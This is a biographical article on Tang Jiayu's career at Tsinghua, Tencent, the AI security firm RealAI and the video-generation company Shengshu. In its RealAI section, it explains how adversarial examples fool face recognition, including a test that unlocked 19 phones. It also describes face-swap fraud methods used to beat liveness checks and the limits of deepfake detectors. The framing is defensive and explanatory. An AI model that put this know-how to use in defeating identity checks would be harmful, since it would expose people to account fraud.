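# The career of Tang Jiayu at Tsinghua, RealAI and Shengshu Technology

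## Computer science at Tsinghua and a first job at Tencent

Tang Jiayu (唐家渝) is a Chinese technology executive. He earned two degrees in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worked as a senior product manager at the internet company Tencent, and then became a vice president of RealAI (瑞莱智慧), an AI security company. In March 2023 he co-founded Shengshu Technology (生数科技), the Beijing company that makes the video generator Vidu, and he was its chief executive for two years. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business news site TMTPost that in March 2025 Luo Yihang, a former ByteDance executive, replaced Tang as chief executive and Tang became president.

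Much of Tang's career is tied to two research groups in Tsinghua's computer science department. Sun Maosong leads THUNLP, which works on natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. According to a profile from about 2018 in THUNLP's *最新动态* ("Latest news"), he had published more than 400 papers and in 1998 became the first scholar at a mainland Chinese institution to publish at ACL, the field's main conference. Zhu Jun leads a machine learning group in the same department. One of his doctoral students, who started in 2017, worked on deep learning and its robustness, according to TMTPost's *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*. Robustness is how well a model performs when its input is noisy or someone has tampered with it.

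Sun and Zhu also have a second affiliation in common, the Tsinghua Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu is its deputy dean, and Sun was its executive deputy dean at the time of the THUNLP profile. RealAI and the core team of Shengshu both came out of this institute. (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research is a different body, despite the similar name.)

### Degrees and dates

Tang Jiayu (Jiayu Tang in Western order) gives the fullest record of his student years on his personal web page. He lists a bachelor's degree from August 2006 to July 2010 and a master's from August 2011 to July 2014, both in Tsinghua's computer science department, with Sun as his master's supervisor. He spent the year between the degrees as a full-time volunteer teacher at Qinghai University in Xining, in China's far west.

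Much of the page covers his volunteering. He led volunteers at the National Aquatics Centre during the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2009 he led part of a relief service for disaster-hit areas of Sichuan. Several of his student awards were for social or public-benefit work, and one from 2012 was for his work as a student counsellor. His main academic award came in 2013, when the Siebel Foundation named him a Siebel Scholar, an award given each year to 85 students at leading graduate schools around the world. Beijing's education commission named him an Outstanding Graduate the following year.

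The laboratory's membership list matches these dates. Tsinghua University's *People* (2013) lists "Jiayu Tang, 2011. Graduate Jul 2014" among THUNLP's former members. It gives a thesis title and first employer for many of the others, but neither for Tang. The employer's name would have settled a question that comes up below.

This student is very probably the later executive. Later profiles of the executive place him in the same department and laboratory, and THUNLP's list has only one Jiayu Tang. The name alone is weak evidence, since "Jiayu" in Latin letters can stand for many combinations of Chinese characters. The evidence also lacks a document, such as an author biography, that explicitly identifies the two as the same person. The student's page doesn't mention Tencent, RealAI or Shengshu, and its last dated entry is from 2015.

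### Two papers on microblogs

Tang's two main research papers both appeared in 2013 and deal with Sina Weibo, then China's most popular microblogging service. People post short messages there, as on Twitter, and over a few years an active user accumulates more than anyone would want to reread.

*Portraying User Life Status from Microblogging Posts* (2013), which Tang wrote as first author with Liu Zhiyuan, Sun Maosong and Liu Jiahua, presents a way to summarize a user's many posts in one picture. Their prototype, LifeCircle, draws an interactive circular chart showing the main topics of each year, the keywords and mood of each month, and the rise and fall in the number of posts.

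The text has to be analysed in several stages before anything can be drawn, and the tools the paper cites for this came largely from the authors' own laboratory. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program must first cut each post into words. The paper cites software for this by Sun and Zhang Kaixu. Zhang had finished a doctorate on the problem at THUNLP in 2012. The next step is to find the words that best characterise a month. The paper cites a method for this that Liu Zhiyuan and Sun had published for Weibo users the year before. Liu's 2011 doctoral thesis was also on keyword extraction.

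Topics are harder, because no single word marks them. The standard tool, which the paper also cites, is a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each body of text as a mixture of topics. The chance of meeting a word $w$ in a text $d$ is then

$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_k P(w \mid k)\,P(k \mid d),$$

where $k$ runs over the topics. Suppose a student's posts for one year are 60% about study and 40% about travel, and that "exam" makes up 5% of the words in the study topic and 0.1% in the travel topic. The model then expects "exam" to make up 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 3%, of everything she writes. In practice the computer works backwards: it sees only the words, and searches for the topics and mixtures that would best account for them.

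The literature behind the paper includes methods for measuring mood. Some rate a phrase by whether it tends to appear near words like "excellent" or "poor", and others use emoticons as a clue to the feeling of the words around them. Averaged over a month, these scores would show at a glance that our student was anxious in June and happier in August, next to the keywords that explain why.

*Portraying User Life Status from Microblogging Posts* tested LifeCircle through case studies. The main finding was that the tool made users nostalgic and reminded them of past events, which, according to the paper, helped people understand themselves and others. This is better evidence of how the tool feels to use than of whether its topics and moods were correct, since a chart can stir up memories even when it gets some months wrong. The journal *Tsinghua Science and Technology* received the paper in December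 2012 and published it at the end of April 2013. It has ten citations in Scopus and seven in Crossref.

Tang, Liu and Sun (2013) presented the companion paper, *Measuring and Visualizing Interest Similarity between Microblog Users*, at a conference on web information management in Beidaihe. It extends the work from one user to two, with a four-part framework for measuring how similar their interests are and showing users the result visually as well as giving a score.

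It begins with keywords again: the program extracts them from each user's posts and lets them stand for that person's interests. It then compares users by ranking. Asking how similar two people are on a scale from 0 to 1 is a bad question, because nobody can answer it consistently. Asking which of two people is closer to a third is much easier. A well-known way to learn from such answers, which the authors cite, is one that the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims devised for training search engines on users' clicks. The program describes each pair of users by a list of numbers $\phi$ and looks for weights $w$ such that

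$$w \cdot \phi(u,a) > w \cdot \phi(u,b)$$

whenever people judge that $a$ is closer to $u$ than $b$ is.

A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Suppose $u$ and $a$ share two very common keywords, "film" and "food", while $u$ and $b$ share one, the name of an obscure board game. If $\phi$ lists the number of shared rare words and then the number of shared common words, it is (0, 2) for $a$ and (1, 0) for $b$. With equal weights, $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, but most people would say that $b$ is the kindred spirit. To match that judgement, the program has to give a rare word more than twice the weight of a common one. With enough such judgements, it can find sensible weights for many features at once.

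An interactive game collected the judgements from Weibo users as they played. The last part of the framework displays two users' common ground in an integrated word cloud, a picture in which more important words are larger. The paper sums up its experiments on Sina Weibo as "encouraging results", which gives little basis for judging the method.

Nearly all of Tang's other student research was also about showing people what a computer had extracted from large amounts of text. He wrote a survey of text visualization in Chinese with Liu and Sun, and co-wrote two papers with Wu Jiayu and Fu Zhiyong on visualizing what people post about city traffic. He and his supervisors applied for two patents on ways of displaying collections of text and images. In the summer of 2013 he spent two months at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with Qu Huamin, a visualization researcher whose work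 on word clouds the similarity paper cites. He also contributed to a Uyghur search engine and co-wrote a textbook on the SQL Server database. Inventing new learning algorithms was never the main aim of his research, though he would later run a company built on one.

### From Sun's laboratory to Zhu's circle

Sun supervised Tang's master's degree. Tang was not a student of Zhu Jun, around whom RealAI and Shengshu developed. None of the papers on Tang's page has Zhu as a co-author, and Tang does not appear in *Alumni*, Tsinghua University's list of former members of Zhu's group. The list does include Xiao Zihao, who took his master's degree with the group in 2018 and went to RealAI.

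The Institute for Artificial Intelligence is the obvious link between Tang and RealAI. Sun, Tang's former supervisor, was its executive deputy dean, and Zhu, whose student went to RealAI, is its deputy dean. The two groups also belonged to one department, where a student as active outside the laboratory as Tang could have met people from Zhu's group. Sun was well placed to introduce Tang, but there is no evidence that he did. Tang had also been out of the university for some years by the time of Sun's profile, so he may just as well have come to RealAI through his work in industry.

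### Tencent's YouTu laboratory

That work is the least documented part of Tang's career. Accounts of it usually go straight from Tsinghua to Tencent, where he was a senior product manager at YouTu (优图), the company's computer vision laboratory. But on a page that is very probably his own, Tang calls himself a software and UED (user experience design) supervisor at TP-LINK, a maker of network equipment, and lists a 2015 award as an outstanding employee there. If the page is his, TP-LINK was his first employer and Tencent came later. Someone who had studied how to present data and then supervised the design of software for its users would be a plausible hire as a product manager.

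The dates Tang joined and left Tencent are unknown, as is the product he managed there. He must have worked there between graduating in July 2014 and moving to RealAI, and the TP-LINK award would mean he started in 2015 at the earliest.

Wang Yachen, the general manager of Tencent Cloud's networking business, described some of YouTu's technology in a 2019 talk on AI in Tencent's data centres and connected devices, *AI在腾讯DC与IoT网络中的应用*, which concentrated on faces. The simplest task is one-to-one matching, where the system checks whether the person at the camera is the person on the identity card. The software also uses liveness detection to check that it is looking at a living person, since otherwise a printed photograph might pass.

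One-to-many search, which is harder, compares a photograph of an unknown person with every face in a database and ranks the most likely matches. According to Wang, YouTu's system could handle databases of more than a hundred million faces. It searched ten million faces in less than a second and one million in under 20 milliseconds. In tests on a database of a million, the right person came first more than 95% of the time when the pictures were identity photographs or selfies. Wang's figure for ordinary surveillance footage was above 85%, depending on the quality of the stored photographs.

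Wang's showpiece was a case in which YouTu's software helped find a child ten years after an abduction, starting from a photograph taken at the age of three. This is much harder than matching a selfie, because the child's face had aged a decade since the photograph. Cases like this made the laboratory known outside the industry. It is not known whether Tang had any part in it.

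## Vice president of RealAI, an AI security company

Tang was a vice president of RealAI, which sells protection for face recognition systems. He joined the company after working at Tencent, where his laboratory built face recognition. In 2021, RealAI's team broke into 19 phones to show why such systems need protection. Tang later co-founded Shengshu, which RealAI helped to incubate.

### A company from the institute

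RealAI (2025) says in a recruitment notice that it was founded in July 2018 and came out of the Tsinghua Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) gives the same month but names a different Tsinghua institute, the Institute for AI Industry Research. The Chinese name printed beside it is correct, so this looks like a translation error.

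Tian Tian was chief executive in March 2021, when Cheng (2021) quoted him in China Daily's *RealAI says next-gen AI needed for China tech edge*. He still held the post in June 2024, according to TMTPost's *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*. Neither article says whether he was also a founder. Xiao Zihao was a co-founder, according to both Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* (2024) and Chen (2023), who also describes him as an algorithm scientist in *为何AI诈骗成功率那么高？* ("Why does AI fraud succeed so often?"). Xiao finished his master's degree in Zhu Jun's group the year the company started, so he must have gone to RealAI more or less directly.

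The tie to Zhu's group has lasted. *RealAI*, the company's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lists a text-generation model called RealSafe-R1-7B. The account that published it has the same username as one of Zhu's doctoral students, whose personal page, *About Me*, lists large-model safety among their interests.

RealAI's sales pitch in 2021 was close to the institute's view of the field. Zhang Bo, the institute's president, told China Daily that AI had made breakthroughs only in recognising images and speech, and that it was no help when knowledge was missing or information incomplete. (Language models have since made the first point outdated.) He wanted a new generation of AI that was safe and reliable, and Tian offered products towards that goal.

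One of them, RealSecure, was for organisations that want to use machine learning on data they can't share. For example, three hospitals might want to train one model without pooling their patients' records. A programmer would normally have to rewrite the whole program to do this, but RealSecure automatically converts an ordinary machine learning program into a distributed, privacy-protecting one. The other product, RealSafe, tests and defends AI models, and Cheng compares it to antivirus software and a firewall. An upgrade announced in March 2021 added a search for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger.

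RealAI's early customers were businesses. The company told Sixth Tone that they included major Chinese banks, mobile networks and technology firms that wanted to protect their platforms and face recognition systems. Notrice reported more than 300 customers in April 2024, but two months later Tian told TMTPost that there were over 100. The two counts may cover different things, but neither article explains the difference.

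### Tang's title and dates

A 2026 profile describes Tang as vice president of RealAI. He is a co-founder of Shengshu, but there is no evidence that he was at RealAI when it began. Chen and Sixth Tone name Xiao as a co-founder of RealAI.

The dates are less clear. He can't have started before July 2018, when the company was founded. He probably left around March 2023, when he co-founded Shengshu, though he could have held both posts for a while. That period is less than five years, and he may have been at RealAI for only part of it.

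His duties there are also unclear. The company was turning a university group's research into products for banks and phone networks. He may have worked on those products, since he had been a product manager at a computer vision laboratory, but that background is not evidence that he contributed to the research.

Tian and Xiao did most of the talking in the press. Cheng and TMTPost quote Tian, while Sixth Tone and Xinmin Weekly, which ran Chen's article, quote Xiao. Tang may well have spoken publicly about AI security, deepfakes or their regulation, as vice presidents of such companies often do, but this coverage doesn't quote him. The opinions below are therefore those of his colleagues.

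### Fooling face recognition

The first of RealAI's two lines of security work concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that an AI system misreads them. Face recognition is a good place to see the problem. The system turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and compares it with the list $y$ that it stored when the owner set up the phone. It unlocks if the similarity $s$ between the two reaches a threshold $\tau$. A stranger's face normally falls well short. The attacker looks for a limited change $\delta$ to the picture such that

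$$s(f(x+\delta),\,y) \geq \tau,$$

even though a person looking at the altered picture would still see a stranger.

A limited change can do this because a picture contains a great many pixels, and small effects add up if they all push the same way. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a stranger scores 0.2. If an attacker alters 10,000 pixels and each alteration raises the score by 0.00005, the total gain is 0.5 and the phone unlocks. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.005, so a dirty lens doesn't open your phone to strangers. Ordinary testing can miss the weakness because the harmful changes are very rare among all possible ones, but an attacker searches for them.

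In January 2021, RealAI tested whether special glasses could defeat face recognition on phones. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reported that the team tested 20 phones and within 15 minutes unlocked all of them except an iPhone 11. The 19 Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to flagships, one of which had gone on sale the month before.

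The team also got past the identity checks of some government and financial apps, and even opened a bank account online in the owner's name. This is arguably more serious than unlocking a phone, because a bank account opened in someone's name can harm them even if their phone is never stolen.

The attack worked on all 19 non-Apple phones, across five brands, which is strong evidence that the weakness was general. The test is much weaker evidence about Apple, since it included only one iPhone. Apple's face recognition also measures the depth of a face, which may be why the attack failed on the iPhone, but Kang gives no reason. RealAI also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a fix for the weakness.

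RealAI's researchers proposed that face recognition apps add a login module that checks each input for signs of an adversarial example. They said the core algorithm behind the attack was hard to develop, but that attacks would become much easier if a hacker released one openly. Such a module needs regular updates, because an attacker who knows how it works can search for an adversarial example that gets past it too.

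### Detecting forged faces

The second line of work concerns deepfakes, convincing forgeries of a person that an attacker may use to deceive people as well as machines. The subject was already political in March 2021, when Chinese regulators summoned 11 technology companies, including Tang's former employer Tencent, to talks about deepfakes on their platforms. Tian linked the two lines of work when he told China Daily that "many current AI systems are actually fragile".

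RealAI's customers had a practical reason to care, because criminals were using forged videos. Xinhua (2022), in *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* ("Face-swap fraud cases appear in several places"), described a gang that police in Hefei had broken up in April 2021. Its members turned still photographs into videos in which the face nodded, blinked, opened its mouth and frowned. They sold the videos for 2 to 10 yuan each to buyers who used them to register phone cards in other people's names. The videos were meant to fool liveness checks like the one in YouTu's software. In Wenzhou, a fraudster used footage that a man had posted on social media to make a face-swapped video of him, and cheated one of the man's friends out of nearly 50,000 yuan.

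Xiao attributed the growth of such fraud to better and more widely available tools. Open-source software let ordinary people make a forgery from a few pictures or a short audio recording. He said some fraudsters simply play a face-swapped video they prepared before the call.

In June 2023 he told Xinmin Weekly that RealAI used AI to beat AI, and outlined two approaches to detecting forged videos. One looks for traces of editing, because swapping a face alters part of each picture and leaves marks that differ from those a camera leaves when it records a real scene. The other looks for behaviour that defies common sense, such as a person going a long time without blinking. RealAI's platform combines these clues to estimate how likely a video is to be a forgery, then handles the video accordingly.

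A detector learns much of this from examples. Engineers train it on forged material, or have it compare neighbouring frames for inconsistencies, such as a jawline that shifts slightly when the head is still. According to Xinmin Weekly, these methods reach 99.9% accuracy on public datasets. The magazine gives no figure for commercial use, but says RealAI's accuracy is among the best in the industry. The uses it mentions are blocking forged faces when financial institutions verify customers, and spotting AI copies of celebrities that sell goods in live streams.

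The 99.9% figure doesn't carry over to new forgeries. A detector trained on one part of a public dataset and tested on another can score very well by learning the flaws of the forgery methods that existed when the dataset was compiled. A new generator has different flaws. For example, the gang in Hefei was already selling faces that blinked two years before Xiao gave the absence of blinking as a clue. According to the article itself, traditional detection was working less and less well as forged voices and faces improved.

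Even if the figure did carry over, it would be less impressive than it sounds, because forgeries are rare. Suppose a bank checks a million customers, 100 of whom are deepfakes. A detector that is wrong once in a thousand times, on real and forged faces alike, will catch nearly all of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 honest people. Only about one alarm in eleven will be a real forgery, and the bank's staff will have to identify the false ones.

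Labelling reduces the amount of generated media that detectors have to identify. In November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for this kind of media. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023. In June 2023 Xiao said that many websites had begun to label AI-generated content as the regulations required. He thought this would help the market for virtual humans without harming its commercial value. But labelling depends on the cooperation of whoever makes the media, which fraudsters have no reason to give.

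### Detection since 2023

RealAI released its first detector for the general public in June 2024, more than a year after Tang had co-founded Shengshu. The tool, RealBelieve, scans web pages and video calls in real time and alerts the user if it finds AI-generated content. Earlier Chinese tools required people to upload a file, which made them useless during a call. Xiao told Sixth Tone that the company decided to make a consumer product because of the launch of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Development took three months, most of it spent shrinking the existing detectors to run on an ordinary computer.

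The company claimed that RealBelieve could flag, within milliseconds, content that was more than 90% AI-generated. That claim does not cover mixed material, and Xiao said the company's biggest difficulty was that criminals increasingly combine human and AI-generated content. In a face swap on a live call, for example, the room, the body and the gestures can all be real.

RealAI supported the launch with figures on losses from AI fraud, which it put at 16.7 million yuan in 2023 and 185.7 million in the first half of 2024. A single case in Hong Kong, in which an employee fell for a forged video conference with senior colleagues, cost HK$200 million, or roughly 185 million yuan. If RealAI counted that case, it makes up almost all of the 2024 figure, and the figures are little help in judging whether fraud was becoming more common.

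The computer scientist Siwei Lyu, who works on detecting deepfakes, wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that fake faces, voices and whole bodies improved during 2025 by far more than many experts had expected. Lyu concluded that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate." This suggests that searching for editing traces will be a weaker defence on its own.

Live face swapping has also become a product. A journalist for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (2026) obtained Haotian AI, Chinese software marketed to scammers, and used it on a gaming laptop to put his own face on another person during a Microsoft Teams call. The copy included his stubble and the bags under his eyes. The software also works on WhatsApp and Zoom. Detectors now have to work during the call, on compressed video that may have lost the faint traces they rely on.

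One alternative is to establish where a recording came from. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to a video as it records, and anyone can later check that nobody has altered the file. The check doesn't depend on what a forgery looks like, so it doesn't have to keep up with new generators. But most genuine recordings have no signature, so a missing one proves very little.

Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, welcomed RealBelieve's speed but told Sixth Tone that technology could hold back fraud only temporarily and that a lasting solution needed regulation. Regulators were still working on a lasting solution in September 2026, when the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026), by two Fudan researchers, again described the difficulties of governing deepfakes.

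## Co-founder and chief executive of Shengshu Technology, 2023 to 2025

Shengshu Technology began in March 2023 as an offshoot of RealAI, which incubated it jointly with the payments company Ant Group and BV Baidu Ventures, a fund set up by the search company Baidu. Tang became chief executive. TMTPost's *Ant Group and Baidu Jointly Invest in AIGC company Shengshu AI* (20 June 2023) already calls him a former vice president of RealAI, so he held both posts for about three months at most, if at all.

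Accounts differ on who founded Shengshu. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Startup Shengshu-AI Bags Nearly USD14 Million in Angel Round* (2023) credits the three companies and says Tang stepped in to run the business. Zhong (2026), in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* ("Shengshu plans Hong Kong listing that may raise over US$500 million"), names Zhu Jun as founder and Bao Fan as co-founder, and leaves Tang out. But Shengshu's own 2024 press release, *Vidu Introduces Subject Consistency in AI Video Creation*, calls Tang a co-founder. Zhong probably left Tang out because the article, which names the new chief executive, was written more than a year after Tang stepped down from that post.

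### Who did what

Newsgd's *Tsinghua unveils China's first Sora-level text-to-video large model Vidu to combat OpenAI* lists the three men's posts in April 2024. Bao, the chief technology officer, was a doctoral student in Zhu's group and had long worked on diffusion models. Zhu was chief scientist, and Tang ran the company. In public, Zhu usually presented the models and explained the science, while Tang talked about resources, competition and uses.

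Zhang Yushuo (2024) writes in *Chinese Startup Shengshu AI Launches Sora-Like Text-to-Video Tool* that the founding team came from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which is almost certainly wrong. TMTPost and Newsgd both name the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Bao and Zhu listed "Institute for AI" as an affiliation on their main 2022 paper. Zhang also writes that Vidu came out one month after the company was founded, but it came out thirteen months after.

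On 19 June 2023 Shengshu announced its first outside funding, an angel round of nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Ant Group led the round, and BV Baidu Ventures and Zhuoyuan Capital also invested. The reported valuation was $100 million. If that figure includes the new money, the investors received about a seventh of the company.

Shengshu was then working mainly on images and 3D objects. Tang told TMTPost that existing models' results were still too uncertain and hard to control, and that they often missed what the user wanted or got the details wrong. He was talking about the quality of a creative tool, such as whether a designer who asks for a three-legged red chair gets one, rather than RealAI's concern with reliable AI. There is no quoted statement from his RealAI years to compare this with. The company expected its images to surpass those of the latest version of Midjourney,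 an American image generator, before the end of 2023.

### U-ViT

The core of Shengshu's technology is older than the company. It is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, engineers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix it with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the mixture is almost all picture, towards 0, where it is almost all noise. A neural network predicts the noise from the mixture, the step number $t$ and a caption $c$. Training minimizes the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$, the squared error of the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$.

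When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and noise of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can reverse the sum and recover 0.8, but a prediction of 0.4 gives 0.875, which is slightly too bright. Predictions are much worse near the start of generation, because many pictures could lie under that much noise. The program therefore removes a little noise at a time and runs the network again on the result.

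The network in most of these models was a U-Net, which shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it. In *All are Worth Words* (2022), Bao, Nie and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer works on a sequence of units called tokens, each of which can draw on information from all the others. Their design, U-ViT, treats the caption, the step number and each small square of the picture as tokens. They kept the U-Net's long connections, which carry fine detail from the early layers straight to the late ones, and found that the pictures got worse without them.

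U-ViT needs small squares to work well, which takes a lot of computation. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 16,384 squares of 2 × 2, and a transformer that compares every square with every other makes about 268 million comparisons in each layer. The team therefore used a second network to compress the picture to a 32 × 32 grid. That leaves 256 squares and about 65,000 comparisons per layer, roughly 4,000 times fewer.

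The design did well in tests, but not in all of them. The usual score, FID, measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On 256 × 256 pictures from the ImageNet collection, U-ViT scored 2.29, while a somewhat smaller model that also used compression but had a U-Net scored 3.60. On 64 × 64 pictures, the best U-ViT scored 4.26, worse than the 2.07 scored by a U-Net of about the same size.

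The U-ViT paper discusses two related designs, VQ-Diffusion and GenViT, that also combine diffusion with a transformer, so it doesn't support Newsgd's description of U-ViT as the world's first architecture to do so. The team has a better claim to have preceded DiT, the similar design on which OpenAI built its video generator Sora. According to ChinAI's *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?*, a newsletter summary of a Chinese interview with Zhu and Tang, the team submitted its paper two months before DiT came out.

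### How Vidu makes a clip

Bao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) described Shengshu's video model in a short paper, *Vidu*. A program first rewrites the user's prompt in a form that suits the model. Vidu then starts from a block of noise representing a whole compressed video, with height, width and duration. U-ViT cuts the block into small 3D pieces, each covering a patch of the screen for a short stretch of time, and predicts the noise in all of them. Vidu removes the noise over many rounds, and a decoder then expands the block into ordinary frames. Because the model generates all the frames together, a piece from the first second can influence one from the last, which helps keep a cat's appearance consistent as the camera circles it.

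Training required a description of every video in a collection too large for people to describe themselves, so the team trained a captioning model to write the descriptions.

A transformer accepts sequences of any length, so the same model can make a still picture or a 16-second clip. But long clips need a lot of computation. If the model compares every piece of a clip with every other piece, a clip four times as long has four times as many pieces and needs sixteen times as many comparisons. This is one reason the supply of computer chips mattered so much to Tang.

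The paper calls Vidu comparable to Sora "to some extent", but gives little evidence. OpenAI had not released Sora, so the team ran OpenAI's published example prompts through Vidu and set the results beside Sora's. The paper shows two of these comparisons, with no scores or independent judges. It also reports occasional flaws in detail and objects that interact in ways that break the laws of physics.

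The paper has ten authors, with Bao first and Zhu last. Tang is not an author of it or of the U-ViT paper, so his part in Vidu was executive. The paper's acknowledgements include Shengshu's data and product teams.

### Catching up with Sora

When OpenAI unveiled Sora in February 2024, Sora's clips ran for up to a minute, while Vidu's reportedly lasted four seconds. The next month Tang told Chinese media, "It's certain that the model can reach Sora's level this year" (Sixth Tone, *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI’s Sora*, 2024), but he couldn't say whether it would take three months or six.

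In the interview that ChinAI summarised, also from March, Tang cited an industry estimate that a company would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's A-series chips to be reasonably well supplied for such work. Shengshu might manage with fewer because it had experience in speeding up training. For comparison, the newsletter put ByteDance's stock of high-end chips at about 200,000. Zhu said that Shengshu had been working on video before Sora appeared, but only on clips of a few seconds, largely because it had far fewer resources than OpenAI.

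*Sora Takes Another Step Forward* (Du and Guan, 2024) reports that Qiming Venture Partners led a round that month worth hundreds of millions of yuan, with BV Baidu Ventures and the AI company Zhipu among the other investors. It also gives an estimate of tens of millions of dollars for training a model like Sora, so one such project could have used up much of the round. zhangxinyue describes a "Pre-A" round in April 2024, led by Baidu and a Beijing government-backed AI fund, with a follow-on investment from Qiming. This looks like a separate round, since the lead investors and the month are different, but the reports are too vague to show how much Shengshu raised in total that year.

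Zhu unveiled Vidu on 27 April 2024 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. It could make 1080p clips of up to 16 seconds. The live demonstration included a clip of a car on a mountain road that was almost identical to one OpenAI had used to launch Sora. Chen Chen, a partner at the consultancy Analysys, said Shengshu had shown it was a leader in China, but that Sora was still far ahead in the length, variety and richness of its videos.

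By early June Vidu could make 32-second clips with sound. Chelsea Sun (2024), in *China's First Sora-level Text-to-video Large Model Vidu Can Generate 32-second Video*, quoted the company as saying that it was "very close to" Sora's level. Tang was more cautious in comments that Sun reported on 1 August in *China-developed Text-to-video Large Model Launched for Global Users*, conceding that Chinese video generation still lagged behind Sora. He compared Sora to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and thought that a team with enough engineering experience could surpass Sora and that Shengshu could match it by the end of the year.

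It's hard to say whether he was right. By June, Vidu could generate videos about half as long as Sora's one-minute videos. Their quality was harder to compare, because outsiders couldn't run both models on the same prompts while OpenAI kept Sora closed. He was probably right that the technology was at an early stage. OpenAI's later announcement *Sora 2 is here* placed the original Sora at an even earlier stage, comparing it to GPT-1. Shengshu has outlasted this rival in the market, as Sora became unavailable on 26 April 2026.

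### From demonstration to product

Vidu opened to users worldwide on 30 July 2024. The public version made much shorter clips than those in the demonstrations. KrASIA's *Can Shengshu’s Vidu AI text-to-video generator outcompete its rivals?* gives their length as 4 or 8 seconds, with upscaling to reach 1080p. Cen (2024) still reported 32 seconds on 10 August in *New Chinese Text-to-Video AI Model Launched*, but that was the makers' figure for what the model could do, not the length available to customers.

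Users could make 20 four-second clips a month for free. The cheapest paid plan cost $19.99 a month for three times as many, or about 33 cents a clip and $5 a minute. Users also paid for clips they discarded, so a minute of usable footage could cost considerably more.

Shengshu claimed that its video generation was the fastest in the industry, taking 30 seconds to make a four-second clip. But Zhang Yushuo reported that Ying, a video tool from Zhipu, which had invested in Shengshu, made six seconds of video in the same time. The two tools may have worked at different resolutions, so this doesn't quite disprove the claim. Vidu 2.0, which Shengshu released in January 2025, cut the time to under 10 seconds and significantly lowered costs.

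Tang's clearest public work on uses for Vidu was demonstrating it for anime, comics and games at ChinaJoy, a games and animation fair that ended on 29 July 2024. Others had already used it to make *Last Robot*, a short 3D animated film, and to digitally restore the murals of the Yongle Palace in Shanxi. For this kind of work, a character has to look the same from one shot to the next so that an editor can join the shots into a story.

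The 2024 paper had already reported an early experiment on this problem, in which the team fine-tuned Vidu on a few pictures of one dog and then used it to produce clips of that dog eating from a bowl or biting its tail. About a month after the worldwide release, Shengshu announced a "subject consistency" feature, and Tang credited the team's dedication and innovation. Even so, Caixin Global's *AI Video Is Becoming a Sector to Watch in China* (2025) reported the following May that complex projects still required several AI video tools and that full-length films were out of reach.

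None of Tang's reported statements as chief executive deals with copyright, labelling or misuse. The omission is notable because he came from a company that detects deepfakes, and Vidu raised all three issues. It could animate existing artwork, which raises the question of who owns the artwork, and keep a face consistent, which could help a forger. China's rules on labelling generated media had taken effect two months before Shengshu began. In July 2024 Vidu's paid plans offered to remove the watermark for commercial use. That watermark may have been only a company logo, and Vidu may have kept some other label in the file, but Sun's report doesn't cover this.

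### Slow sales

Shengshu was arguably slow to turn its research into products and sales under Tang. Its design for combining diffusion with a transformer predated the company by six months, but the public couldn't use Vidu until sixteen months after the founding. Aishi Technology, a Beijing rival founded a month after Shengshu, launched the international version of its video tool PixVerse in January 2024. Kuaishou, which runs a large short-video app, earned over 150 million yuan from its video generator Kling in the first quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global. That is about one and a half times Shengshu's entire angel round. There is no comparable sales figure for Shengshu.

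The comparison is harsh in some ways. Kuaishou is a far larger company with its own audience. PixVerse's early clips lasted only a few seconds, and Shengshu had spent much of 2023 on images and 3D objects. Zhu said in March 2024 that limited computing power had forced the team to choose its priorities, which partly excuses the late start in video but wouldn't explain any weak sales after the release.

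Tang has no known public reply to the criticism. When Luo Yihang succeeded him in March 2025, the company stressed Luo's commercial experience.

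## The move from chief executive to president in 2025, and public honours

Luo Yihang came to Shengshu from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business. Accounts of his job there differ slightly. zhangxinyue calls him head of its AI unit, and Zhong says he was in charge of AI solutions. Liu Lishan (2026), in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* ("3.4 billion yuan! Shengshu's B+ round sets a record"), says he ran the AI application product line. All three descriptions fit a job getting businesses to use AI. Luo also graduated from Tsinghua, but from the automation department rather than computer science.

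### Who took over what

Luo took charge of research and development, products, sales and the management of staff. Tang kept strategy, branding, finance and administration. A chief executive normally has the final say in all of these areas, so Tang gave up authority over the four that Luo took. The title of president doesn't show how much authority he had left, because its meaning varies between companies. It isn't known whether he reported to Luo or directly to the board.

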